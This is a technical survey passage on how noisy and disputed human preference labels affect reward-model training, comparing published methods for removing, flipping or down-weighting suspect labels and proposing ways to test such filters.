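*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for reward models that judge text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Annotators wrote a criterion for each comparison, such as whether a poem describes the cats in a picture, and three people then labelled each pair. The researchers removed 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the three people couldn't reach a consensus. Together, the two stages removed 38% of the samples and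 left 3,725 pairs, so the dataset probably started with about 6,000.

The first stage is safer because it removes badly posed questions regardless of how anyone answered them, so it can't favour one side of a dispute. The second stage removes difficult cases along with mistakes. The annotators were PhD students in computer science, so the 15% is a poor estimate of how many items a crowd would dispute.

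Jin and colleagues report an alpha of 0.701 but don't make clear whether they calculated it before or after removing the disputed pairs. If they calculated it afterwards, alpha before the removal would have been about 0.47, assuming that the three possible answers were equally common and that each removed pair had three different answers.

Dropping disputed pairs makes sense for a benchmark, because a test question needs a clear answer, but the case for dropping them from training data is weaker. In the experiment by Gooding and Mansoor, the reward model that best predicted workers' choices was trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels. Disputed pairs in a chatbot dataset also tend to concern particular subjects, such as poems or refusals, so filtering for consensus removes more data on those subjects than on others.

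### Labels that contradict a reward model

A reward model fits thousands of labels at once, so a label that conflicts with its scores may be a mistake. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to HH-RLHF, the crowd-labelled data that Anthropic released from its early assistant.

1. Train ten reward models on the same labels, each in a different random order.
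2. For each pair, subtract the score of the answer the worker rejected from the score of the answer the worker chose.
3. Average this lead over the ten models, and sort the pairs by it.

About 25% of the pairs had a negative average lead, meaning that the models on average scored the answer the worker had rejected higher. In one pair, about how to study for a test, the rejected answer was 5.86 points ahead, so the label is probably wrong. Another pair had a lead of almost zero. Both answers responded to a request for a running plan with a question, one about the kind of running and the other about the kind of programme. These answers are about equally good, so the label is hardly a mistake.

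The researchers had GPT-4 label a separate validation set. GPT-4's labels matched the workers' on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest leads, 54.4% of those with leads near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest leads. The researchers also divided the training data into tenths by lead and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing.

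The ten models' judgments are not independent, however, because all ten learned from the same labels. If most workers prefer long answers, the models will probably favor them too, and the filter will mark the workers who chose a better short answer. GPT-4 may also favor long answers. Reward models trained without noise removal scored higher on the original human labels in the validation set than those trained with it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the models reproduce mistakes in the human labels. That explanation may be right, but a project that wants to know what people prefer should have someone read a sample of the contradicted labels before accepting it.

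### Two reward models that check each other

A filter can also run while the reward model is training. A simple version skips the labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability. But if the model has already learned a wrong label, it will assign that label a high probability and the filter will keep it, so early mistakes become permanent.

*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) describes Collaborative Reward Modeling, a method that trains two models and has each choose data for the other.

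1. Both models calculate the probability of every label in a small batch.
2. Each selects the labels with the highest probabilities. The share it selects is one minus the expected error rate, so with a batch of 64 and an expected rate of 20%, it selects 51.
3. Each model trains on the labels that the other selected.
4. In each pass through the data, training moves from pairs with a large score difference to pairs with a small one, which keeps the two models at a similar level.

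In the researchers' test, this worked better than having each model select its own data. It helps most with mistakes that only one model has learned. If a bias is common in the dataset, both models will probably learn it and pass the biased labels to each other.

The method also needs an estimate of the error rate. Selecting anywhere from 70% to 90% of the labels gave competitive results, so the estimate can be rough.

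### Selecting pairs with a large score gap

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) train a first reward model, calculate the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair, and drop the pairs whose gap is below a threshold. They then train the final model on the remaining pairs.

This filter resembles the one used by Wang and colleagues, but it has a different effect because it ignores the sign of the gap. It keeps a pair whenever the model scores one response much higher than the other, even if the label favours the lower-scoring response. It therefore removes close pairs and keeps the most suspicious labels. The researchers had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs, 12 times each. Its judgements matched the original labels 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, and less than half the time in the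 fifth with the smallest. The filter would have kept the pairs with the largest gaps, including the 17% that didn't match.

The mathematical argument for the filter also has a weak step. One label per pair gives a slightly different training loss from the one we would get by asking a very large number of people, and Lin and colleagues argue that the difference is smallest when the gaps are large and similar. Their formula multiplies two averages, which is valid only if a pair's score gap is unrelated to the probability that its label is right. But they calculate that probability from the gap. Without this step, the difference for a pair with gap Δ and a label that matches the model is

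$$\frac{\Delta}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

This is zero when the scores are equal, rises to 0.28 at a gap of about 1.3, then falls. The argument therefore doesn't justify dropping the closest pairs. Dropping them may still help in practice, but experiments would have to show that.

### How many clean labels a dataset is worth

Every filter trades quantity for accuracy, and a simple calculation shows when the trade is worth making. Suppose careful judges would prefer answers with a source in 60% of a large set of comparisons. If a quarter of the labels flip at random, those answers win only 55%. Their lead over an even split has halved, but the random variation in the count has hardly changed. Detecting half the lead with the same confidence takes four times as many labels, so each of these labels is worth a quarter of a clean one. In general, if N labels have an error rate of e, they are worth about

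$$N(1-2e)^2$$

clean labels. In the invented case below, a project runs the same filter twice.

| | Labels | Error rate | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10,000 | 25% | 2,500 |
| After the first round | 7,000 | 15% | 3,430 |
| After the second round | 3,000 | 8% | about 2,120 |

The first round of filtering helps, but the second leaves the project worse off than if it had never filtered. The first round removed 3,000 labels, of which 1,450 were wrong, so the removed labels were close to random and nearly useless. The second removed 4,000 labels, of which 810 were wrong, an error rate of 20%, which is lower than that of the original dataset.

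A project can estimate e by having an expert relabel a random sample before and after each round. The sample has to be fairly large. If the expert finds errors in 15% of 200 labels, the true rate could be from about 11% to 21%, and the 7,000 labels could be equivalent to between 2,400 and 4,300 clean ones.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, and that careful judges are close to evenly split. Errors reduce a label's value more on clear-cut questions. If 95% of careful judges would choose one side, a label with a 25% chance of being wrong is worth only 6% as much as a clean one.

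Above all, a filter's chance of removing an error must not depend on the content of the answers, but with real filters it often does. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 pairs match a long, confident, false answer with a short, true one, and workers choose the false one 60% of the time. The other 9,500 pairs have 20% errors. A reward model trained on all of this learns to prefer the long answers, and the project then drops the labels that contradict the model, including correct labels that favor the short answers.

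| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, correct labels | 7,600 | 7,100 |
| Ordinary pairs, wrong labels | 1,900 | 400 |
| Misleading pairs, correct labels | 200 | 0 |
| Misleading pairs, wrong labels | 300 | 300 |
| Overall error rate | 22% | 9% |
| Worth in clean labels, by the formula | about 3,140 | about 5,250 |

Every remaining label on the misleading pairs teaches the model to prefer a confident falsehood, because the filter removed the workers who noticed it. The formula still counts this as a great success. A project should therefore count removals separately for each kind of content and have an expert review any kind from which the filter removed an unusually large share of labels.

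### Removing, flipping and down-weighting

A project can remove a suspicious label, flip it so that the rejected output becomes the winner, or keep it with a smaller weight in training. The right choice depends on how many of the suspicious labels are wrong. Suppose a dataset has 4,000 trusted labels, 10% of which are wrong, and 1,000 suspicious ones. The formula, extended to allow for weights, gives these values for the whole dataset, measured in clean labels.

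| Wrong among the doubtful labels | Keep | Remove | Flip | Best weight, without flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,592 | 2,560 | 1,568 | 2,720 |
| 50% | 2,048 | 2,560 | 2,048 | 2,560 |
| 80% | 1,352 | 2,560 | 2,888 | 2,560 |

The best weight for labels with a 30% error rate is half that of a trusted label. At error rates of 50% and 80%, the best weight is zero, which is the same as removing the labels. Down-weighting is therefore never worse than removal if the project knows the error rates, but it gains only about 6% here.

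Flipping labels is the riskiest choice, because it does great damage in the first row even though it's the best option in the last. Wang and colleagues got better reward models by flipping the lowest-scoring pairs in HH-RLHF, where GPT-4 disagreed with about 84% of the labels. They add that flipping helps only if a project can identify the wrong labels accurately. Flipping the ambiguous pairs would only replace one arbitrary answer with another.

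*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combines removing and flipping labels for simulated robots that learn while labels are still coming in. The reward model gives each label a probability p, and the program compares −ln p with two thresholds. It keeps the label if −ln p is below the lower threshold, flips it if −ln p is above 6.9 (p below about 0.1%), and otherwise leaves it out. The program repeats the comparison each time the reward model updates, so a label left out early can return later.

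The lower threshold changes during training:

$$-\ln\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho + \beta s$$

ρ is the largest loss among the labels that the program trusted at the last update. If no correct label has a loss above ρ, the model gives every correct label a probability of at least e^(−ρ), so a wrong label can't have more than 1 − e^(−ρ), which is 18% when ρ is 0.2. The first two terms turn this limit into a threshold.

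The last term makes the filter more tolerant, because a robot that has just learned something new will produce clips unlike any the model was trained on. The quantity s is the standard deviation of −ln p, and β falls from 3 to 1. If s is 0.5, the program keeps labels with a probability above 4% at first and above 11% later.

The researchers tested the parts separately, using scripted labels that they had flipped at random. Every version in the table also had a "warm start", in which the reward model first learns to reward the robot for reaching unfamiliar situations. The walker figures are scores, and the button figures are success rates for a robot arm.

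| | Walker, 10% errors | Walker, 30% errors | Button, 10% errors | Button, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 821 | 483 | 92.7% | 25.8% |
| Flipping only | 886 | 492 | 89.8% | 35.1% |
| Removal only | 842 | 693 | 96.9% | 51.4% |
| Both | 909 | 741 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

With 30% errors, removal helped far more than flipping. Using both gave the highest averages, but each figure comes from only five runs, and the walker's improvement from 693 to 741 is well within the variation between runs.

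A simpler filter, which drops a growing share of the worst-fitting labels up to a maximum of 30%, scored 572 on the walker and 74.1% on the button with the same errors. Without the warm start, the two thresholds scored only 457 and 64.7%, so much of the method's advantage over the simpler filter may come from the warm start. The simpler filter also benefited from a maximum that exactly matched the error rate the researchers had chosen.

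Cheng and colleagues also collected 100 labels from real people, five students in unrelated subjects who knew only that a one-legged robot should learn to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward written by experts, yet the robot learned to do several backflips in a row. By the formula, 100 labels with 40% random errors are equivalent to four clean ones. Four labels could hardly have taught the robot to do this, so most of the contradictions were probably not random. The students may have differed from the experts mainly on close pairs, or had a different but sensible idea of a good flip.

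### Keeping every label and correcting the loss

A project that knows its error rate can also leave the dataset alone and change how the reward model learns from it. If a worker chose A, let ℓ(A) be the ordinary loss for that label, and ℓ(B) the loss if the worker had chosen B instead. With an error rate of e, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(A) - e\,\ell(B)}{1-2e}$$

Suppose a quarter of labels are wrong and the reward model scores A one point above B. The ordinary losses are 0.31 for A and 1.31 for B. The corrected losses are 1.5 × 0.31 − 0.5 × 1.31 = −0.19 for a label that favours A, and 1.81 for one that favours B. If A is truly better, three labels in four will favour it, and the average loss is 0.75 × (−0.19) + 0.25 × 1.81 = 0.31. That is exactly the loss from a clean label. (The formulas for corrected losses printed by Zhang, Jing and colleagues contain an error. The second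 term should have the two responses the other way round.)

The correction removes the bias but can't restore the lost information. As the error rate e approaches a half, the weights become very large, and so does the random variation between batches. At an error rate of 40%, the weights are 3 and −2.

Label smoothing is a milder alternative that uses the loss (1 − e)ℓ(A) + eℓ(B). It treats each label as uncertain, which discourages extreme scores but doesn't remove the bias. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that workers answer at random 10% of the time has a similar effect.

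Zhang, Jing and colleagues compared these losses with their own filter on three preference datasets to which they had added random errors. The figures below are the average share of test pairs that the reward models got right, recalculated from the separate results.

| Errors added | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Corrected loss | Two reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 74.1% | 76.9% |
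| 20% | 67.8% | 69.9% | 70.0% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 62.8% | 61.9% | 62.3% | 68.2% |

The filter did best on average at every level, even though the corrected loss is designed for this kind of random error. One reason may be that the datasets already contained mistakes. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 40% at random would bring the error rate to 44%, and a correction for 40% would be too weak.

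The top row is harder to interpret. By default, the filter removes nothing when the expected error rate is zero. If the researchers used zero for the top row, the improvement came from training on easy pairs first, which may also explain some of the advantage in the other rows. The 62.8% is also doubtful, because one of the five results behind it is identical, including every subscore, to a result from a different dataset without added errors.

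Label smoothing did no better for the robots. With 30% errors, Cheng and colleagues' walker scored 425 with it and 431 without.

A single error rate is also unrealistic because people make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Xu and colleagues estimate a rate for each pair, using logistic regression on features such as the lengths of the answers and the difference between their rewards. They first fit this error model using what the language model has already learned, then update the language model and the error model in turn. In principle, this fits real labels better. But if the language model has already learned to prefer long answers, the method may treat correct labels that favor short ones as probable errors, as a filter would.

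### What to record

A project can undo a filter only if it keeps the original labels unchanged. Flipping labels is the easiest way to lose the originals, because a flipped label looks just like any other. Each filter should therefore write its decisions to a separate file, with one row per label.

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Label, item and worker numbers | 4182, 917, W36 |
| Original answer | Left |
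| Version of the instructions | 3 |
| Filter and its place in the order | Reward model, second |
| Score and threshold | −3.1, with flipping below −2 |
| Decision | Flip to right |
| Weight in training | 1 |

The project should also keep the code, random seeds and reward models that produced the scores, since a retrained model can give slightly different scores. Undoing an early filter usually means rerunning the later ones. Restoring one worker's labels, for example, changes the competence estimates of other workers, the combined labels and the reward model trained on them.

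Before filtering, it's worth setting aside a few hundred random items for an expert to label and keeping them out of every filter. Testing a filter on data that has already been filtered would make it look more accurate than it is, because the difficult cases would be missing. The expert's labels also help when a worker appeals. If a worker explains why the gait rule favours the slower robot and turns out to be right, the project team can find and restore every label they discarded for the same reason.

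## What noise and filtering do to the trained system

A filter can make the remaining labels more accurate and still produce a worse system, because it also shrinks the dataset and may change its subject matter. The only way to find out whether a filter helps is to train on the labels and test the resulting system. The earliest experiments of this kind added known errors to correct labels. Later ones cleaned real datasets, where nobody knows for certain which labels are wrong.

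### Robots and deliberately wrong labels

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) trained simulated robots on labels from six scripted programs, five of them with different faults. The faultless program always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Another did the same but reversed 10% of its answers at random. A third chose by probability, so it often got close pairs wrong. A fourth judged mostly by the end of the clip, giving a moment 20 steps before the end 12% of the weight of the last one. The other two answered correctly, except that one called close pairs a tie and the other skipped pairs in which both clips were poor.

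The reversed answers and the probabilistic ones often led to poor performance. Marking pairs as ties or skipping them was more useful than giving perfect labels on the hardest task, which was making a four-legged robot walk. That is mildly reassuring for projects that offer "equal" and "can't tell" buttons, although these answers came from programs, and a crowd worker might also press those buttons out of confusion.

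Lee and colleagues show the sizes of these effects only in charts, but Cheng and colleagues give numbers for PEBBLE, one of the two algorithms Lee and colleagues tested. With perfect labels, the walker scored 877 and a robot arm pressed a button in every attempt. With 10% of labels flipped, the walker scored 749 and the arm succeeded 93% of the time. With 30% flipped, the walker scored 431 and the arm succeeded 22% of the time, even though both had twice as many labels as at 10%.

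The same researchers then varied both the number of labels and the error rate, this time with their own filter running. Their results are a good test of the previous section's formula, in which N labels with an error rate of e are worth about N(1 − 2e)² clean ones. In the table, N is 500 for the walker, 2,000 for the four-legged robot and 10,000 for the button.

| Labels | Wrong | Worth in clean labels | Walker | Four-legged robot | Button |
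|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 30% | 0.16 N | 493 | 117 | 39% |
| 2N | 30% | 0.32 N | 741 | 301 | 80% |
| N | 20% | 0.36 N | 806 | 400 | 92% |
| N | 10% | 0.64 N | 909 | 484 | 99.9% |
| 2N | 20% | 0.72 N | 894 | 477 | 93% |

When the rows are sorted by the formula, the scores of all three robots rise from each row to the next, except in the last row, where the small drop is within the variation between runs. The match may be partly luck, because each figure comes from five runs and the formula doesn't account for the filter. Still, it suggests that collecting more labels can make up for many random errors.

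### Language models tolerate more

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) tested how wrong labels affect training, using a summarising task and a chatbot task. The researchers trained a large reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model wrote eight answers to each prompt. A program sorted these into four pairs, labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one, and then made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong. The researchers trained the smaller model on these labels with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and counted how often its new answers scored higher than its answers from before this training.

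When less than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The 30-point drop highlighted in the abstract therefore applies to labels that are already nearly random. The trained model still won more than half the time with 45% of labels wrong, and fell below half only at 50%, when the labels were completely random.

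The number of labels probably explains much of the difference from the robots. If the researchers used every training prompt, the summarising task had about 370,000 pairs. By the formula, these would be worth 3,700 clean labels even with 45% errors, while the walker's 500 labels with 10% errors were worth 320. The language model could also write passable summaries before it saw any preference labels, whereas the robots had never been shown their task. A win rate above 50% only means that the model improved on those earlier summaries. The robots' early wrong labels also affected what they tried next, and therefore which clips were labelled.

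The researchers tried three kinds of error: random flips, errors concentrated on close pairs, and errors from random noise in the scores. At the same error rate, all three did about the same damage. This is a little surprising, because a wrong label affects the model more when the pair is obvious, and only random flips are as common on obvious pairs as on close ones. Perhaps two answers from the same model rarely differ enough for this to matter.

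Gao and colleagues tried to make training more cautious with a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, and with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Neither helped, but dropping low-confidence labels did help with certain kinds of error. In 2025, Zhang, Jing and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, and the ordinary reward models they tested still learned something.

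### How real errors differ

The artificial errors in these experiments are independent from one pair to the next, and most don't favour any particular kind of answer, but real workers' errors often do. For example, suppose length has nothing to do with quality and 20% of labels are wrong. If the errors are random, long answers win half the time, and the reward model learns nothing about length. If every error favours the longer answer, long answers win 70% of the time, and the reward model gives them an extra 0.85 points.

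Under the idealised training process that Shapira and colleagues analysed, a policy that gave long answers half the time before training would give them 70% of the time after training at a strength of 1, and 84% at a strength of 2. Collecting more labels would not correct this increase.

Real errors can also be less harmful than random ones, as the students' labels for the backflipping robot suggest. Cheng and colleagues call for simulated errors that are closer to people's. Until someone has such a simulation, a project can't use a tolerance for 20% or 30% of random flips to work out how many human errors its system can withstand.

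### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four public datasets. Crowd workers labelled two of these, Anthropic's HH-RLHF (160,800 training pairs) and HelpSteer2 (8,677). GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback (54,825), and people working with an AI system labelled PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996).

The methods look for bad data in five ways:

- GPT-4o scores both answers and marks the label as wrong if the rejected answer scores higher.
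- Eight reward models, trained on the dataset itself, find the labels that fit their scores worst. This is close to the filter of Wang and colleagues.
- Six public reward models vote on each label. A label counts as wrong if all six contradict it, or, in another version, if more than half do.
- A language model measures how much the prompt helps it predict the answer. One version uses this measure for the chosen answer alone, and another compares the two answers.
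- A tagging program keeps 6,000 prompts, either the most complex or the most varied, without looking at the labels.

After cleaning the data, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, to imitate the chosen answers and then trained it further with DPO. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to the finished model's answers. Scores are comparable only within a column.

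| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Own reward models, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Own reward models, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| All six public models, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six public models, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
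| Majority of public models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of public models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Most varied prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Prediction measure, chosen answer, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Prediction measure, both answers, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Prediction measure, both answers, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

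Cleaning lowered the score in 30 of the 52 cases. Only one method, removing every pair whose label the majority of public models contradicted, beat no cleaning on all four datasets. This method raised the score in 30 of 32 cases across eight training algorithms and the four datasets. With four other language models, it raised the score in all eight cases on HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, so its benefit depends on the dataset. None of these language models had more than 8 billion parameters.

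Removing data did better than flipping labels in 16 of 20 comparisons. To see why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had marked and 50 that it had kept. Many of the marked pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Both answers to such a prompt tend to be generic or made up, so neither should be preferred. Some of the marked labels were correct, and flipping made them wrong.

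Flipping labels did help the robots in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but every wrong label there was a reversed one, so flipping corrected it. HH-RLHF may contain more errors of that kind, because flipping by majority vote raised its score from 6.00 to 7.01, and Wang and colleagues also had success with flipping on it.

The researchers' explanation of why six models did better than GPT-4o alone is less convincing. They say that when both answers are bad, GPT-4o has to guess, so it keeps about half of these pairs, while the six models give mixed votes and are more likely to remove them. But if each model guesses independently, at least four of the six will vote against a label only 34% of the time, so the vote would remove fewer of these pairs than GPT-4o does.

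### Who judged the cleaned models

Without true labels, the researchers couldn't measure how many errors each method found or how many good labels it removed. They could judge a method only by evaluating the model it produced, and AI systems did nearly all of that evaluation.

Besides the reward model, the evaluation used GPT-4o to compare the cleaned and uncleaned models' answers to 200 prompts. Ties counted as wins for the cleaned model, so a score above 50% does not necessarily show improvement. If two models were equally good and tied on 20% of prompts, the cleaned one would score 60%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods scored at least 58% by this measure, although ten lowered the reward score.

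GPT-4o judged the answers and was also used to clean the data, but there is no obvious sign that its judgements favoured models trained on data it had cleaned. When GPT-4o removed pairs from HH-RLHF, the model trained on the remaining data scored only 49%, compared with 71% when pairs were removed by majority vote. The researchers also compared GPT-4o's judgements with human ones on 50 pairs of answers from a single comparison. They describe the agreement (kappa) as high but don't report the value.

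The scoring reward model wasn't one of the six that voted, but it may rate answers similarly, so a filter that removes whatever public reward models rate poorly could raise the score without producing answers that people prefer. Majority removal also mostly scored best with two other reward models, although one of them belongs to the same family as a voting model. A blind comparison by people on all four datasets would have been much stronger evidence.

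The tables also give only one figure per setting, with no measure of variation between runs, and some results suggest that this variation was large. Removing 10% of HelpSteer2 using the dataset's own reward models lowered the score from 6.51 to 5.66, but removing 20% gave 6.53. It is hard to see why removing the first tenth would lower the score so much and removing the next tenth would restore it. For this method and the two-answer prediction measure, the main table also shows the best result from four removal rates, which favors them over methods with only one result.

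Yeh and Li conclude that smaller, cleaner datasets can beat larger, noisier ones, but cleaner data does not explain every win by a smaller dataset in their results. Keeping only the 6,000 most complex prompts in HH-RLHF discarded 96% of the data and raised the score from 6.00 to 6.72, although this method does not involve checking whether the labels are right.

Complex prompts may be better training data, but a smaller dataset also means less training. Each model went through its data once in batches of 64, which is about 94 updates for 6,000 pairs and 2,500 for all of HH-RLHF. Stopping early on the full dataset, or training on 6,000 random pairs, might have worked just as well, but the tables include neither comparison.

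### Filtering out inconsistent people

A filter meant to remove unreliable workers can also change which opinions a dataset contains. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that projects should first ask whether an answer reflects a preference at all. They distinguish genuine preferences, which stay much the same a month later or when the question is reworded, from constructed preferences, which people make up on the spot, and absent preferences, where people have none but answer because the task requires it.

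Some of the examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The researchers examined 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical answer at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to absent preferences, 14 to constructed ones, four to misreading or confusion about the task, and one to a genuine but unsettled view. These judgements depended heavily on the content of the answers. For example, the researchers classed a preference about a greeting as absent if they couldn't think of a reason to care about it, but a careless click would look the same. Because they chose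 only inconsistent cases, the sample can't show how common absent preferences are among all labels.

Another test of filtering's effect used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful various requests to an AI system were.

1. Three language models sort the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. A request counts towards a theme only if all three agree.
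2. For each person and each theme with at least five ratings, a program calculates the variance of the ratings, which measures how spread out they are.
3. The program draws random sets of the same number of ratings from everything that person rated, and averages their variances.
4. It divides the first variance by the second.

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do across unrelated requests. The researchers take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but the ratio doesn't test whether anyone would repeat their ratings. Suppose two people rate five privacy requests, and both would give the same ratings again next week. One gives 100, 100, 100, 95 and 95, and the other gives 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. If random sets of their ratings have a variance of 1,000, the first person's ratio is 0.006 and the second's is 0.8. A filter that removes people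 with high ratios would remove the second person, who may just distinguish more carefully between serious and trivial requests.

This may help to explain the main result, which is that people with high ratios gave lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65). The paper's abstract puts the effect of removing them at more than 13 points on average, and at 18.6% of requests changing from harmful to harmless or the reverse. Both figures need some correction:

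- The 13 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the people and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.
- The appendix describes simulated panels of five people, with a request counting as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, 17 requests changed when only consistent people took part, and 11 changed when only inconsistent people did. Together these make 28, which would be 18.6% of about 150 requests, but the paper doesn't explain the percentage. If that is where it comes from, removing inconsistent people changed about 11% of requests.

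Removing a random half of the people would also have changed some requests near the threshold, and the researchers don't report that comparison. They also didn't train a reward model, and they say it is an open question whether this filtering would improve one.

### Lost opinions and hard questions

Yeh and Li acknowledge that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. On PluriHarms, a consistency filter would mostly remove people who are more permissive about harm. If the ratings are supposed to represent public opinion, removing these people changes the result the project set out to measure.

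Demographic groups seem less at risk of being filtered out unevenly in this case. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, sex, race, education, income, politics and religion explained almost none of the inconsistency. That analysis included only 97 people, so small effects could have gone unnoticed. A different filter could also still remove one group more than others.

Filtering can also remove hard questions. In the same analysis, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variation in inconsistency that these traits left unexplained, while differences between people accounted for only about a tenth. A person's score therefore depends largely on the subjects they had to judge. If a project deleted the most inconsistent themes, its reward model would have the least guidance on the subjects that people find hardest.

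Ghafouri and colleagues say a project can drop or down-weight answers that reflect no preference, such as scores for greetings. They recommend improving the question where people construct their preferences on the spot, and keeping genuine disagreement in the data. Repeated items are a better basis for these decisions than the variance ratio.

### A three-way comparison

A project can test its filter by training a separate model on each of three datasets: the full dataset, the filtered dataset, and a random sample of the full dataset that is as large as the filtered one. The random sample shows the effect of discarding the same amount of data without a filter. Gooding and Mansoor came close to this design, since one of their four reward models trained on a random sample as large as the selected ones, but none trained on the full dataset.

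1. Before any filtering, set aside a random sample of pairs for testing. Careful judges label them without seeing the workers' answers or the filter's scores.
2. Filter the remaining data, then draw the random sample.
3. Train a reward model on each version with the same settings, and repeat this with several random seeds and several random samples.
4. Compare the three on the test pairs. If the budget allows, also train a policy with each reward model, and have people compare the policies' outputs without knowing which is which.

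| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Filtered data beats both others | The filter helps |
| Filtered data beats the random sample but not the full dataset | The filter finds bad labels but removes too many pairs |
| Filtered data and the random sample do equally well, and both beat the full dataset | Less training helped, and the filter made no difference |
| The random sample beats the filtered data | The filter removes useful labels |

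If every model goes through its data once, the model trained on the full dataset gets more updates than the other two. A second run on the full dataset, stopped after the same number of updates as the other two, shows how much of any difference comes from the length of training.

Which version scores higher can depend on the test labels. For example, Wang and colleagues' reward models did better on the workers' original labels when trained without noise removal. If workers stand in for the designers, the designers or experts should label the test pairs. If the goal is to learn what the public thinks, each pair needs several labels from a new sample of the public, and the disagreements should be kept.

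The test set also has to be fairly large. Suppose two reward models give different answers on 15% of the test pairs, and one is 3 percentage points more accurate. With 300 pairs, they would differ on 45, and the more accurate model would be right on 27 of those and the other on 18, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 pairs, the split would be 90 to 60, which is unlikely to be chance. Labelling 1,000 pairs takes under three hours at ten seconds per robot clip comparison, but 83 hours at five minutes per chatbot comparison.

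The overall result can hide damage to one kind of content, such as the confident falsehoods in the previous section's example. The project should also report results by subject and add test pairs on rare but important subjects, such as medical advice, because a random sample of 1,000 pairs may contain only a few of these.
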